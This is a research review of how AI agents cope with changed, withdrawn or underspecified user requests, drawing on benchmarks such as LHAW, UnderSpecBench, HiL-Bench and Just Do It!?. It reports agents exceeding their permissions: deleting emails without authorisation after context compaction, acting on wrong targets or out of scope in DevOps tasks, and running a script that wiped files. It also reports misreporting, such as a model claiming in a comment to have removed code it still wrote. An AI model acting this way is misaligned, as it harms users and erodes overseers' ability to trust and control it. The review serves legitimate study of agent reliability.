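StateForge uses a language model, called the tracker, to update a list of what currently holds after each user message. The list separates the user's stated requirements from the conclusions that follow from them. If the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, the tracker removes it and every conclusion that depends on it.

For the staff meeting, the list might look like this before the change:

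- **Stated:** 12 people, Lisbon, 12–14 May, at most €15,000, vegetarian menu
- **Concluded from Lisbon, the dates and the number of people:** €6,000 left for meals and rooms
- **Concluded from the dates:** staff must keep 12–14 May free

When the organiser writes that the meeting will be in Porto, the tracker changes the city and deletes the €6,000, which was based on Lisbon prices. It keeps the third line because the dates still hold.

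StateForge keeps the old conversation in place and inserts the new list between it and the user's latest message. Another part of the harness checks the format of the final answer and can make the agent try again.

StateForge raised the share of fully correct answers from 26.4% to 36.8% and the mean score by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171). This gain depends on a competent tracker. In a later run, the score was 0.428 with a tracker of 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.399 with one of 9 billion, a difference that could be chance. With a 2-billion-parameter tracker, it was only 0.156. Training can make up for small size. In a separate evaluation, it raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter tracker from 0.266 to 0.445.

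The same later run gives little evidence that the gain came from removing outdated conclusions. Zhang and colleagues replaced StateForge's list with two kinds of ordinary recap, using the same number of model calls and the same amount of text. The recaps scored 0.441 and 0.403, and neither differed from StateForge's 0.428 by more than chance could explain. With the correct goal, the score in this run was 0.551, so accuracy clearly matters. It is still unproven that tracking which conclusion depends on which requirement also matters.

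### Why summaries and compaction don't fix the problem

Many harnesses already shorten an agent's history, which could also remove old requirements. Zhang and colleagues tried two such harnesses on the same medium-difficulty conversations, and neither made much difference. The untouched conversation scored 0.367, compared with 0.354 for Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and 0.392 for OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two stages.

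Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a summary can keep an old value alongside the new one, or keep a conclusion such as the €6,000. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often it happened. It is also unclear why a recap seemed to help more than a running summary, especially since the two results come from different runs.

Shortening a history can also remove the new information. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 78 questions about facts that change during a conversation, such as where somebody lives. The agent read the conversation one session at a time and had to answer from its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters. GPT-5.4 got 92% right with the full conversation and 77% from its notes. In most of the wrong answers from notes, the fact was missing from the notes or the agent had never updated it. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied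 that it had no information about her.

More space for notes didn't help in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini and 25 questions. Accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when Patel lengthened the conversations from about two sessions to 48, and it stayed at 28% when he allowed 24 times as many characters for notes. The larger notes corrected four answers but made four others wrong. The added sessions contained unrelated material, so the drop shows the effect of a longer conversation, not more changes. Patel asked only about facts that had changed, so the test doesn't show whether notes preserve unchanged facts any better.

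Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on artificial conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its correct answers on the 78 real questions rose from 7 to 13. The gain came from a single training run, and 13 out of 78 is still a very low score.

An agent can also lose a requirement that the user never changed. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, which replaces the agent's context with a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such side constraints on average. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the unauthorized deletions to 13 sessions in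 100.

A correction is just another sentence in the history, so a summary could presumably drop it in the same way. If the summary kept Lisbon and left out Porto, the agent would have no sign that anything had changed. Wang and colleagues' constraints stay in force throughout, so their results don't show how often summaries drop corrections.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide these losses. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), forced compaction barely changed the scores of models that can read a million tokens at once. But in real coding sessions, it dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. An instruction like "don't touch the payment code," given halfway through a project, is therefore more likely to be lost than a request for a new button.

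### Failures that don't involve obeying an old requirement

In the IntentFlux conversations that Zhang and colleagues inspected, agents often correctly left a withdrawn requirement out of the final answer. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake after a replacement was to use the new value but put it in the wrong place. For example, an agent might notice that the user has changed a train's destination to Porto but enter Porto as the departure city.

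Function calling is also the exception to the rule that more changes do more damage. Changes still lowered scores on these tasks. Qwen3.5-122B, for instance, scored 0.952 on the single request and 0.667 with changes. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher on the hard conversations (0.705) than on the easy ones (0.657), which is difficult to explain if every extra old value makes a mistake more likely.

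In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether models keep obeying withdrawn requirements. The user asked for a Python program with several extra functions that do nothing, then withdrew the request for one of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases with two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. It occasionally claimed in a comment to have removed the function. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote the withdrawn function in about 600 attempts each.

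The error appeared as soon as the user withdrew the function and became no more common over the following turns. Replacing the whole conversation with a clean list of current requirements eliminated the error, although 6% of the resulting programs were so badly formatted that Zhu's software couldn't read them. Zhu's test is easier than moving a meeting because nothing else in the program depends on an empty function, so the agent only has to leave it out. Strong models pass this test but do badly on IntentFlux, which suggests that much of their trouble has another cause, perhaps difficulty combining the requirements that remain.

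The loss was smaller when the agent used live tools. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel. Changes to the requirements lowered its partial-credit score from 0.697 to 0.594, but it fully solved 19% of the tasks with or without them. When the simulated user repeated the whole final goal at the end, the partial-credit score was 0.720, so a benchmark that always included this reminder would not have shown the loss. The tasks may also have been too hard to reveal a drop in complete successes, since the model fully solved so few even without changes.

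### What happens inside the model

To produce the next word, a language model weights how much each earlier piece of text contributes. These weights are called attention. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied how open models divide attention between old and new values. In a simple test, Qwen2.5-7B read text that repeatedly assigned new values to a variable, then had to give the latest one. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. The model made almost no errors on texts of the same length without reassignments.

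A model can answer with an old value even when the current one is still present in its internal numbers. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the current value from those numbers at the moment the model answers. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3% to 7% with randomly shuffled labels. However, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model itself used the information.

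Attention went to the wrong place more often in these failures. Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to old values,

ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

where A_old and A_current are the total weights on the old and current values. After adjusting for length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones. They explain the effect with a simplified model that copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If there are k old values, the odds of copying the current one are

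P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here s_c is the attention score of the current value, s₁ to s_k are the scores of the old ones, and T controls how much score differences matter. Suppose the organiser has moved the meeting from Lisbon to Madrid, then to Seville and finally to Porto. If all four cities had equal scores, this simplified model would name Porto only one time in four, even though nothing has erased it. Real models needn't give the cities equal scores, but the formula shows how several old values can together outweigh the current one, even if no single old value would.

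To test whether attention causes the errors, Guo and colleagues shifted attention from the old values to the current one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%. Writing the current value just before the question raised it only to 65%, so this model often erred even when the prompt stated the answer, much as Qwen3.5-122B did in Zhang and colleagues' oracle condition. Qwen2.5-3B, however, reached 99% with the written reminder. Shifting attention has limited use as a repair because it requires a program that has already identified the current value.

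Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that models keep traces of an old value after a single correction. In the test, a text says that a meeting is on Thursday and then corrects the day to Monday. In eight of nine open models, the withdrawn statement made Thursday about 2 to 10 times more likely, relative to Monday, than in a comparison text where Thursday was the day of a dinner. A model may still answer correctly despite this shift. In three of the nine models, the old statement affected the answer directly, while in the other six its effect came through later text, including the correction itself.

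Researchers agree that old values interfere with newer ones, but disagree about which old values do the most harm. Guo and colleagues' models mostly returned recent ones, whereas *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) describes early values intruding on later ones in tests of 39 models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, and that telling a model to ignore earlier values helps little.

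Stronger models do much better on the simple versions of these tests. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues therefore tried warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, each of which can depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Opus's failures were due to a limit on output length. Both models got all 40 right when they received only the final state. But an agent can also fail on such a log because it makes a mistake in one of the many steps, not because it attends too much to an old value. The internal measurements cover only open models, so the idea that the same mechanism explains the failures of GPT or Claude models on IntentFlux is conjecture.

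The idea that old conclusions outlive the requirements behind them is also largely conjecture. The best support from inside models is indirect. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set the first yes-or-no answer that 22 open models gave about a subject and found that this changed their answers to a different question about the same subject. But nobody had withdrawn the reason for the first answer. A direct test would be to remove every mention of Lisbon from the agent's history, leave the note about the €6,000, and check whether the agent still uses that figure to book rooms in Porto.

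## What does an unclear request cost on a long task?

An agent can build on a wrong assumption even if the user never changes the request. Suppose the organiser of the staff meeting had asked for "somewhere central" instead of naming Lisbon. The organiser means a hotel in the centre of Lisbon, where most of the 12 people work. The agent takes the phrase to mean a city in the middle of Europe and chooses Frankfurt. It then books flights, reserves rooms, calculates that €4,000 remains for meals, finds a vegetarian restaurant and sends the invitations.

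The finished plan meets every requirement the organiser wrote down, and nothing in it looks wrong. But the organiser can't use it, because the flights, rooms, budget, restaurant and invitations all depend on the choice of Frankfurt.

### How one guess spreads

A gap in the request does more damage on a long task because more work depends on each guess. If the agent guesses the city correctly 80% of the time and five later steps depend on it, the agent wastes one step on average. If 50 steps depend on it, the agent wastes ten on average, although the guess is no harder.

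Requests for long tasks also tend to leave more details unstated. An agent that has to guess three unrelated details, each with an 80% chance of being right, gets all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). But a longer task also gives the agent more chances to notice a mistake. It might open a staff list, see that nine people live in Lisbon and reconsider Frankfurt.

Researchers have seen early mistakes spread in this way. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), web agents split long instructions into many dependent requests, so an ambiguity can carry over from one to the next. *VagueBench* (2026) reports that embodied agents, which control a robot or simulated body, often chose the wrong target early when instructions were vaguer, and later steps then failed too.

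Checking a report's citations may not reveal that an unclear request has left the report incomplete. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be*, tested three research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They removed limits such as a time period from the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday ones (NSAIDs became "pain relievers"), or took out preferences about the answer. The reports then covered significantly less of what the complete questions asked for. But for the two agents whose citations they checked, the share of cited documents that supported the text barely changed.

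None of these studies varied the length of a task while keeping the gap the same. It is reasonable to infer that the damage grows with length, but nobody has measured how fast.

### How LHAW puts gaps into long tasks

The most direct evidence from long tasks comes from Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI. For their benchmark, *LHAW*, they took 188 tasks that agents could do at least partly when the request was complete, and made 285 versions with information missing. The tasks come from MCP-Atlas (work with many online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Pu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of missing information:

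- **Goal:** what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" leaves open what kind of summary, and for whom.
- **Constraint:** the limits and methods that apply. "Book a reasonable flight" gives no budget.
- **Input:** where the material is. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say which one or where to find it.
- **Context:** background that the user takes for granted. "Send the report to the team" doesn't say which team.

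A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first marks the pieces of information in each request that it could remove. It rates each piece for criticality (how badly a wrong value would hurt the result) and guessability (how easily an agent could find the value without being told). Both ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and together they give a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and the agent can't find the right name any other way. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing the folder.

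The model then deletes one or two pieces and edits the wording so it still reads smoothly. In one office task, the original request specifies sky-blue header cells and includes the exact colour code. The shortened request is only to change the background colour.

Pu and colleagues also tested vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue". On tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19% of the vague requests and 30% of the requests with the information deleted. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while obviously missing information may prompt it to ask. If so, asking for "somewhere central" could be worse than not mentioning a place.

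### Sorting gaps by what happens

Not every gap matters, and it is hard to tell which ones do by reading the request. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each shortened request several times and compared how the runs ended. They describe the end of a run by which of the task's checks it passed and failed, and sort the gaps into three types:

| Type of gap | Result of the runs | What it would mean for "somewhere central" |
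|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No run succeeds | Every run books the wrong city |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently | Some runs book Lisbon and others Frankfurt |
| Benign | Every run succeeds in the same way | The staff list shows that everyone works in Lisbon, so every run books there |

They discard a request if the deletion turns it into a different but complete task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users". An agent that returns every user has completed the new request correctly, so marking it wrong would not measure the effect of unclear requests.

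A gap's type depends on the agent as well as the request. A better agent might find the staff list that a weaker one missed, which would make an outcome-critical gap benign. Chance also affects the type when there are only a few runs, because an agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

### How much success falls, and how much asking restores

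Pu and colleagues tested each shortened request with and without a tool that let the agent ask the user questions. The simulated user knew the original request and answered questions about the missing pieces, but told the agent to use its best judgment about anything else. The table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over the models tested.

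| Source of tasks | Complete request | Information missing | Information missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 |

Giving agents a tool to ask the user questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to unclear requests on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. A user who gets only one attempt would see lower success rates than the reported ones.

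Most of the loss came from outcome-critical gaps. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task when given the complete request. It solved 14% of the requests with outcome-critical gaps, 73% of those with divergent gaps and 90% of those with benign gaps. With the tool, these figures rose to 70%, 77% and 100%.

In Scale AI's summary of the research, also titled *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) argue that asking for clarification doesn't fully restore performance because gaps can "cascade into downstream failures once execution begins". That fits the Frankfurt example, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a badly worded question or a misread answer. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved, which guaranteed those three models a score of 100% on the complete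 requests. The models would probably have failed a few of these tasks on a fresh set of attempts.

The tool helped some models much more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91% with the tool, slightly above the 88% it scored with complete requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% with or without the tool, compared with 96% on complete requests. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs and Sonnet in only 11%, so Sonnet got little of the available information.

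Some of GPT-5.2's gain may come from how Pu and colleagues sorted the gaps. Without the tool, it solved none of the 31 requests with outcome-critical gaps and all 69 of the others, which is exactly the split that the definitions produce. Pu and colleagues most likely used GPT-5.2's own runs to determine the types. If so, the 31 would include some requests that it failed by bad luck and could have solved on another try without asking anything. Sonnet solved 45% of the same 31 without help.

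### Missing and ambiguous information compared

Pu and colleagues studied requests with missing information, not requests with several reasonable readings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes the input files and tools, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do or access. They ran each version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

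For example, the complete instructions for one task are to submit the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instructions are to submit "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, they give only the file's location. In every version, the agent succeeds only if it submits the number of lines and follows all the rules in the complete instructions, including rules it never saw. The table gives percentages of runs, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

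| Request | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Did both | Asked for information | Estimated gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
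| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three areas, but Pu and colleagues found that vague wording did more harm than deletion. These results may not conflict, because Huang and colleagues often removed a whole goal, which left almost nothing to work from, while Pu and colleagues compared two ways of hiding the same detail.

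Unclear goals and context mostly stopped agents from finishing. When the context was ambiguous, agents also used 69% more text than with complete requests, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. With unclear constraints, agents finished about as often as usual but broke rules along the way, which is more dangerous for a user who looks only at the result.

The last column does not come from runs in which somebody answered the agent's questions. Nobody replied to any of them. Instead, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent had asked for information and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

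estimated gain = average of C × (F − J)

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of the three matching runs with the complete request that succeeded. If an agent asks which city the organiser has in mind and then stops, and it succeeded in two of the three runs with the complete request, the estimate counts the stopped run as two thirds of a success.

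Averaged over ambiguous and missing information, the estimated gain in success was about 15 points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints. For constraints, the share of tasks finished rose by only about 1 point. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that one question gets all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had known it from the start. They also don't count any rule the agent broke before asking. In LHAW, where the simulated user did answer, models usually still scored lower than on complete requests.

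The gain for constraints was small because agents rarely asked about them, and an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. When constraints were missing, answers raised estimated success from 0% to 65% among the runs in which the agent asked, but these were only 4.9% of all runs.

The zero in the table also reflects how Huang and colleagues wrote the requests. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent to open protected files. The version with missing constraints drops this rule, encourages the agent to use any "validation material that appears useful", and describes one of the protected files as the validation packet for the task. A careful human assistant might well open it too. The runs were also short, averaging 7 to 10 turns, so they show the effect of an incomplete request but not how that effect grows on a long task.

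### Acting on the wrong thing

Some wrong guesses damage things outside the task. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the same request, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of possible damage. A request might name the exact item to delete or just say "the old one". At the higher damage level, the same action takes place on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo.

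Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, with no human confirming the actions. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. Depending on the combination, agents acted on a wrong target in 13% to 32% of runs and went beyond the permitted scope in 25% to 44%. A single run could count as both, and 27% to 46% of runs had at least one of these errors. The higher rates in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

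The next table also covers only those runs. Each cell gives two percentages, either for the clearest and least clear levels or for low and high possible damage, in that order.

| What varied | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the action | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Clarity of the target | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
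| Possible damage | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

An unclear target did far more harm than an unclear action. An agent can often work out what to do with an item if it is the only one that fits the description, but if several fit, the agent has to pick one. Ji and colleagues found that agents tended to choose something plausible from the surrounding files instead of checking with the user.

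Cues about possible damage had almost no effect, even on whether the agents acted at all. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was low and 64.0% when it was high. By contrast, a sensible assistant who is unsure about the city might still draft an itinerary for Frankfurt, but would check before paying a nonrefundable hotel deposit.

The result might not hold for the strongest current agents, because Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. They also varied the possible damage over only two levels. The tasks mostly call for a single correct action, so the experiment measures how often a first guess is wrong but not what happens to later work that depends on it.

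### Do artificial gaps exaggerate the problem?

People usually leave out what they think is obvious, whereas LHAW's procedure selects details that are important and hard to guess. The losses it measures could therefore be much larger than those from ordinary requests. To address this, Pu and colleagues identify the harmless gaps by experiment and report them separately. Of the 233 shortened requests they made from TheAgentCompany tasks, only 15 had harmless gaps. This shows that agents can cope with some missing information, but not how common harmless gaps are in practice.

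The average loss depends heavily on the mix of gap types. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues chose a mix of 50% outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of these requests without asking. With a mix of 10% outcome-critical, 20% divergent and 70% benign gaps, the same success rates for each type would have given an overall success rate of 79%.

Real requests leave out a great deal. Wen and colleagues collected 203 research conversations in which users reworded their question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them the final question added information missing from the first. When the researchers shortened the final questions, GPT-4o could barely tell the shortened versions from the users' own first questions. It was right 58% and 54% of the time in two tests where guessing would give 50%, so the artificial gaps were fairly realistic in form. But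 the conversations came from three junior researchers, and the sample excluded cases where the user was satisfied with the first answer, which makes gaps look more common than they are.

For software, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *RealSWE*, using 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, seven models' success rates fell by 4 to 8 points, averaging 6.4. The drop on LHAW's software tasks was 18 points. The models and scoring rules differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that deliberately chosen gaps lower success rates more than typical ones do.

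Requests that look complete can also contain harmful gaps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts when details added to existing benchmark requests spelled out what counted as success. But those details came from the scoring program, so they may have helped more than an ordinary user's explanation would.

Kim and colleagues also found that many of the details developers leave out don't affect success. For bug fixes, adding the steps to reproduce the problem or details of the computer system made no measurable difference, but stating how the program should behave raised success by 8 points. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised success by up to 7 points. Only about 5% of the real requests included this kind of information.

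## Why do agents guess instead of asking?

Sometimes a guess is the right choice, because a question takes the user's time and the answer may not change anything. But suppose the agent planning the staff meeting is about to pay a nonrefundable hotel deposit of €2,000 and has a 30% chance of having misunderstood "somewhere central". If it pays now, the expected loss is 0.3 × €2,000 = €600. If it asks first, the only cost is a €50 delay, so asking saves €550 on average.

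### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists call the €600 the value of information. It is the expected result of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

value of information = E[max_a U(a, I)] − max_a E[U(a, I)]

U(a, I) is what action a is worth if the user wants I, and E is the average over everything the user might want. If a correct booking is worth €0 and a wrong one −€2,000, the first term is €0 because an agent that knows the answer books the right city. The second term is −€600, the expected result of booking the more likely city.

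If p is the chance of a wrong guess, L the loss it causes and c the cost of a question, asking pays when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

Here c / L is 50 / 2,000, so asking saves money on average whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%. This assumes the reply resolves the ambiguity. If the reply had only a 50% chance of being useful, the net gain would fall from €550 to €250.

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the user's arrival deadline would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

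To do this calculation for the hotel, the agent has to know that "somewhere central" could mean something else, how likely that is, and what a wrong booking would cost. If it puts the chance of a mistake at 1% instead of 30%, it will expect to lose €30 by asking and will book Frankfurt. Agents may also give too little weight to the harm an error could do. In the DevOps experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents acted about as often when a mistake could do serious damage as when it couldn't.

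### Missing the gap

Many agents don't reliably notice that a request is incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o summarized each report, leaving out much of the detail, such as error messages and pieces of code. An agent got either the full report or the summary, with one of three instructions. The mild one allowed it to ask if anything was unclear, the medium one told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success.

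Each cell below gives the percentage of summaries on which the agent asked a question, then the same percentage for full reports. An ideal agent would score close to 100 / 0.

| Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
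| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Only the two Sonnet models came close to the ideal, and each needed a different instruction to do so. When encouraged to ask, Llama asked about nearly every task, whether or not the description was complete. Qwen3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would look like one that never asked. They chose this limit because models that don't ask early rarely ask later. The six models they tested are also well behind current ones.

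In a separate experiment, the models were required to ask questions, and a simulated user with the full report answered them. Up to 74% more summaries led to a correct repair than in runs without questions, which is about the relative gain of going from 23 to 40 repairs in 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, and Llama reached 54%. The models could evidently use the answers, though they seldom asked questions unless required to.

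### Asking the wrong questions

An agent that asks questions may ask about the wrong thing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks. Experts in each field put three to five gaps into every task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop must be.

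The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks each question against a list of the gaps. It returns the missing information if the question matches one, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues combine two shares into a single score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of questions that match a gap, and R is the share of gaps that the agent settles. If an agent settles four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of which match a gap, then R = 0.8 and P = 0.08. Its Ask-F1 is only 0.145, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

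Each cell in the next table gives the percentages for the database tasks and then the software tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps settled | Questions that matched a gap | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 / 67.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 14.0 / 23.5 | 55.3 / 56.5 | 22.3 / 33.2 |
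| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 / 67.3 | 17.3 / 1.3 | 22.7 / 27.0 | 54.3 / 52.3 | 32.1 / 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 / 84.7 | 35.3 / 5.3 | 59.2 / 36.2 | 35.6 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 / 69.1 | 39.3 / 9.4 | 61.2 / 34.6 | 54.3 / 26.3 | 57.5 / 29.9 |

The GPT models asked too few questions. About half of their questions were good, but they left roughly three quarters or more of the gaps unresolved. Gemini resolved more gaps on the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions there matched none of the listed gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but about three quarters of its questions on the software tasks matched none of the listed gaps.

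The fall in success overstates how badly the agents judged when to ask, because missing a single gap fails the whole task. The share of matching questions may also be too harsh a measure, since a sensible question about something not on the list counts against the agent. HiL-Bench also includes only tasks that agents almost always failed without asking, so it can't show whether an agent knows when a guess would be good enough.

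Most of the gaps become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Asking questions only at the start would therefore have missed most of them.

### Carrying on regardless

Some agents notice that they lack something and go ahead anyway. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. The GPT models more often worked confidently from a false belief, with no doubt to act on.

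In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it makes sense. They gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Thirty were ambiguous, 30 were contradictory or impossible, and 30 looked harmless until the agent saw the material involved, such as a threat it was supposed to post as a comment.

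In one of the ambiguous tasks, the user says that a script in the current folder tidies up the files and asks the agent to run it, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted every file.

On the ambiguous tasks, the models set out to take harmful actions 74.0% of the time on average and completed them 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, at 56.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 90.0%. Over all 90 tasks, the averages were 80.8% for intention and 41.3% for completion. Llama 3.2 11B intended harmful actions about as often as the larger models, so it completed few of them because it was less capable, not because it was more careful.

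These rates don't apply to ordinary requests. Shayegani and colleagues revised the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, and didn't test clear requests for comparison. The tasks were also short, with at most 15 steps. The agents had no user to consult, so the careful choice was to open both scripts or stop. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to reflect before each action, lowered the rates but left a substantial risk.

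### Does training teach agents to guess?

A common explanation is that training rewards answers more than questions. Developers train models partly on people's choices between two possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that these raters usually see only the next reply. They speculate that a complete answer based on an assumption can then look better than a question whose benefit would come later.

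Their experiment supports part of it. They trained three small models to ask questions about short factual queries, with GPT-4 playing the user. One version of each model learned from ratings of single replies, and another from results after the simulated user had responded. The second version gave better final answers. Its F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers, were 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3 and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

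But every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the result suggests that ratings of single replies favour worse questions. It doesn't show whether they discourage asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could either ask or answer. Learning from later results raised the share of queries on which Llama 2 asked from 12% to 56%, but they didn't train a matching version on single-reply ratings. Llama 2's choices of when to ask agreed with people's judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% for random choices.

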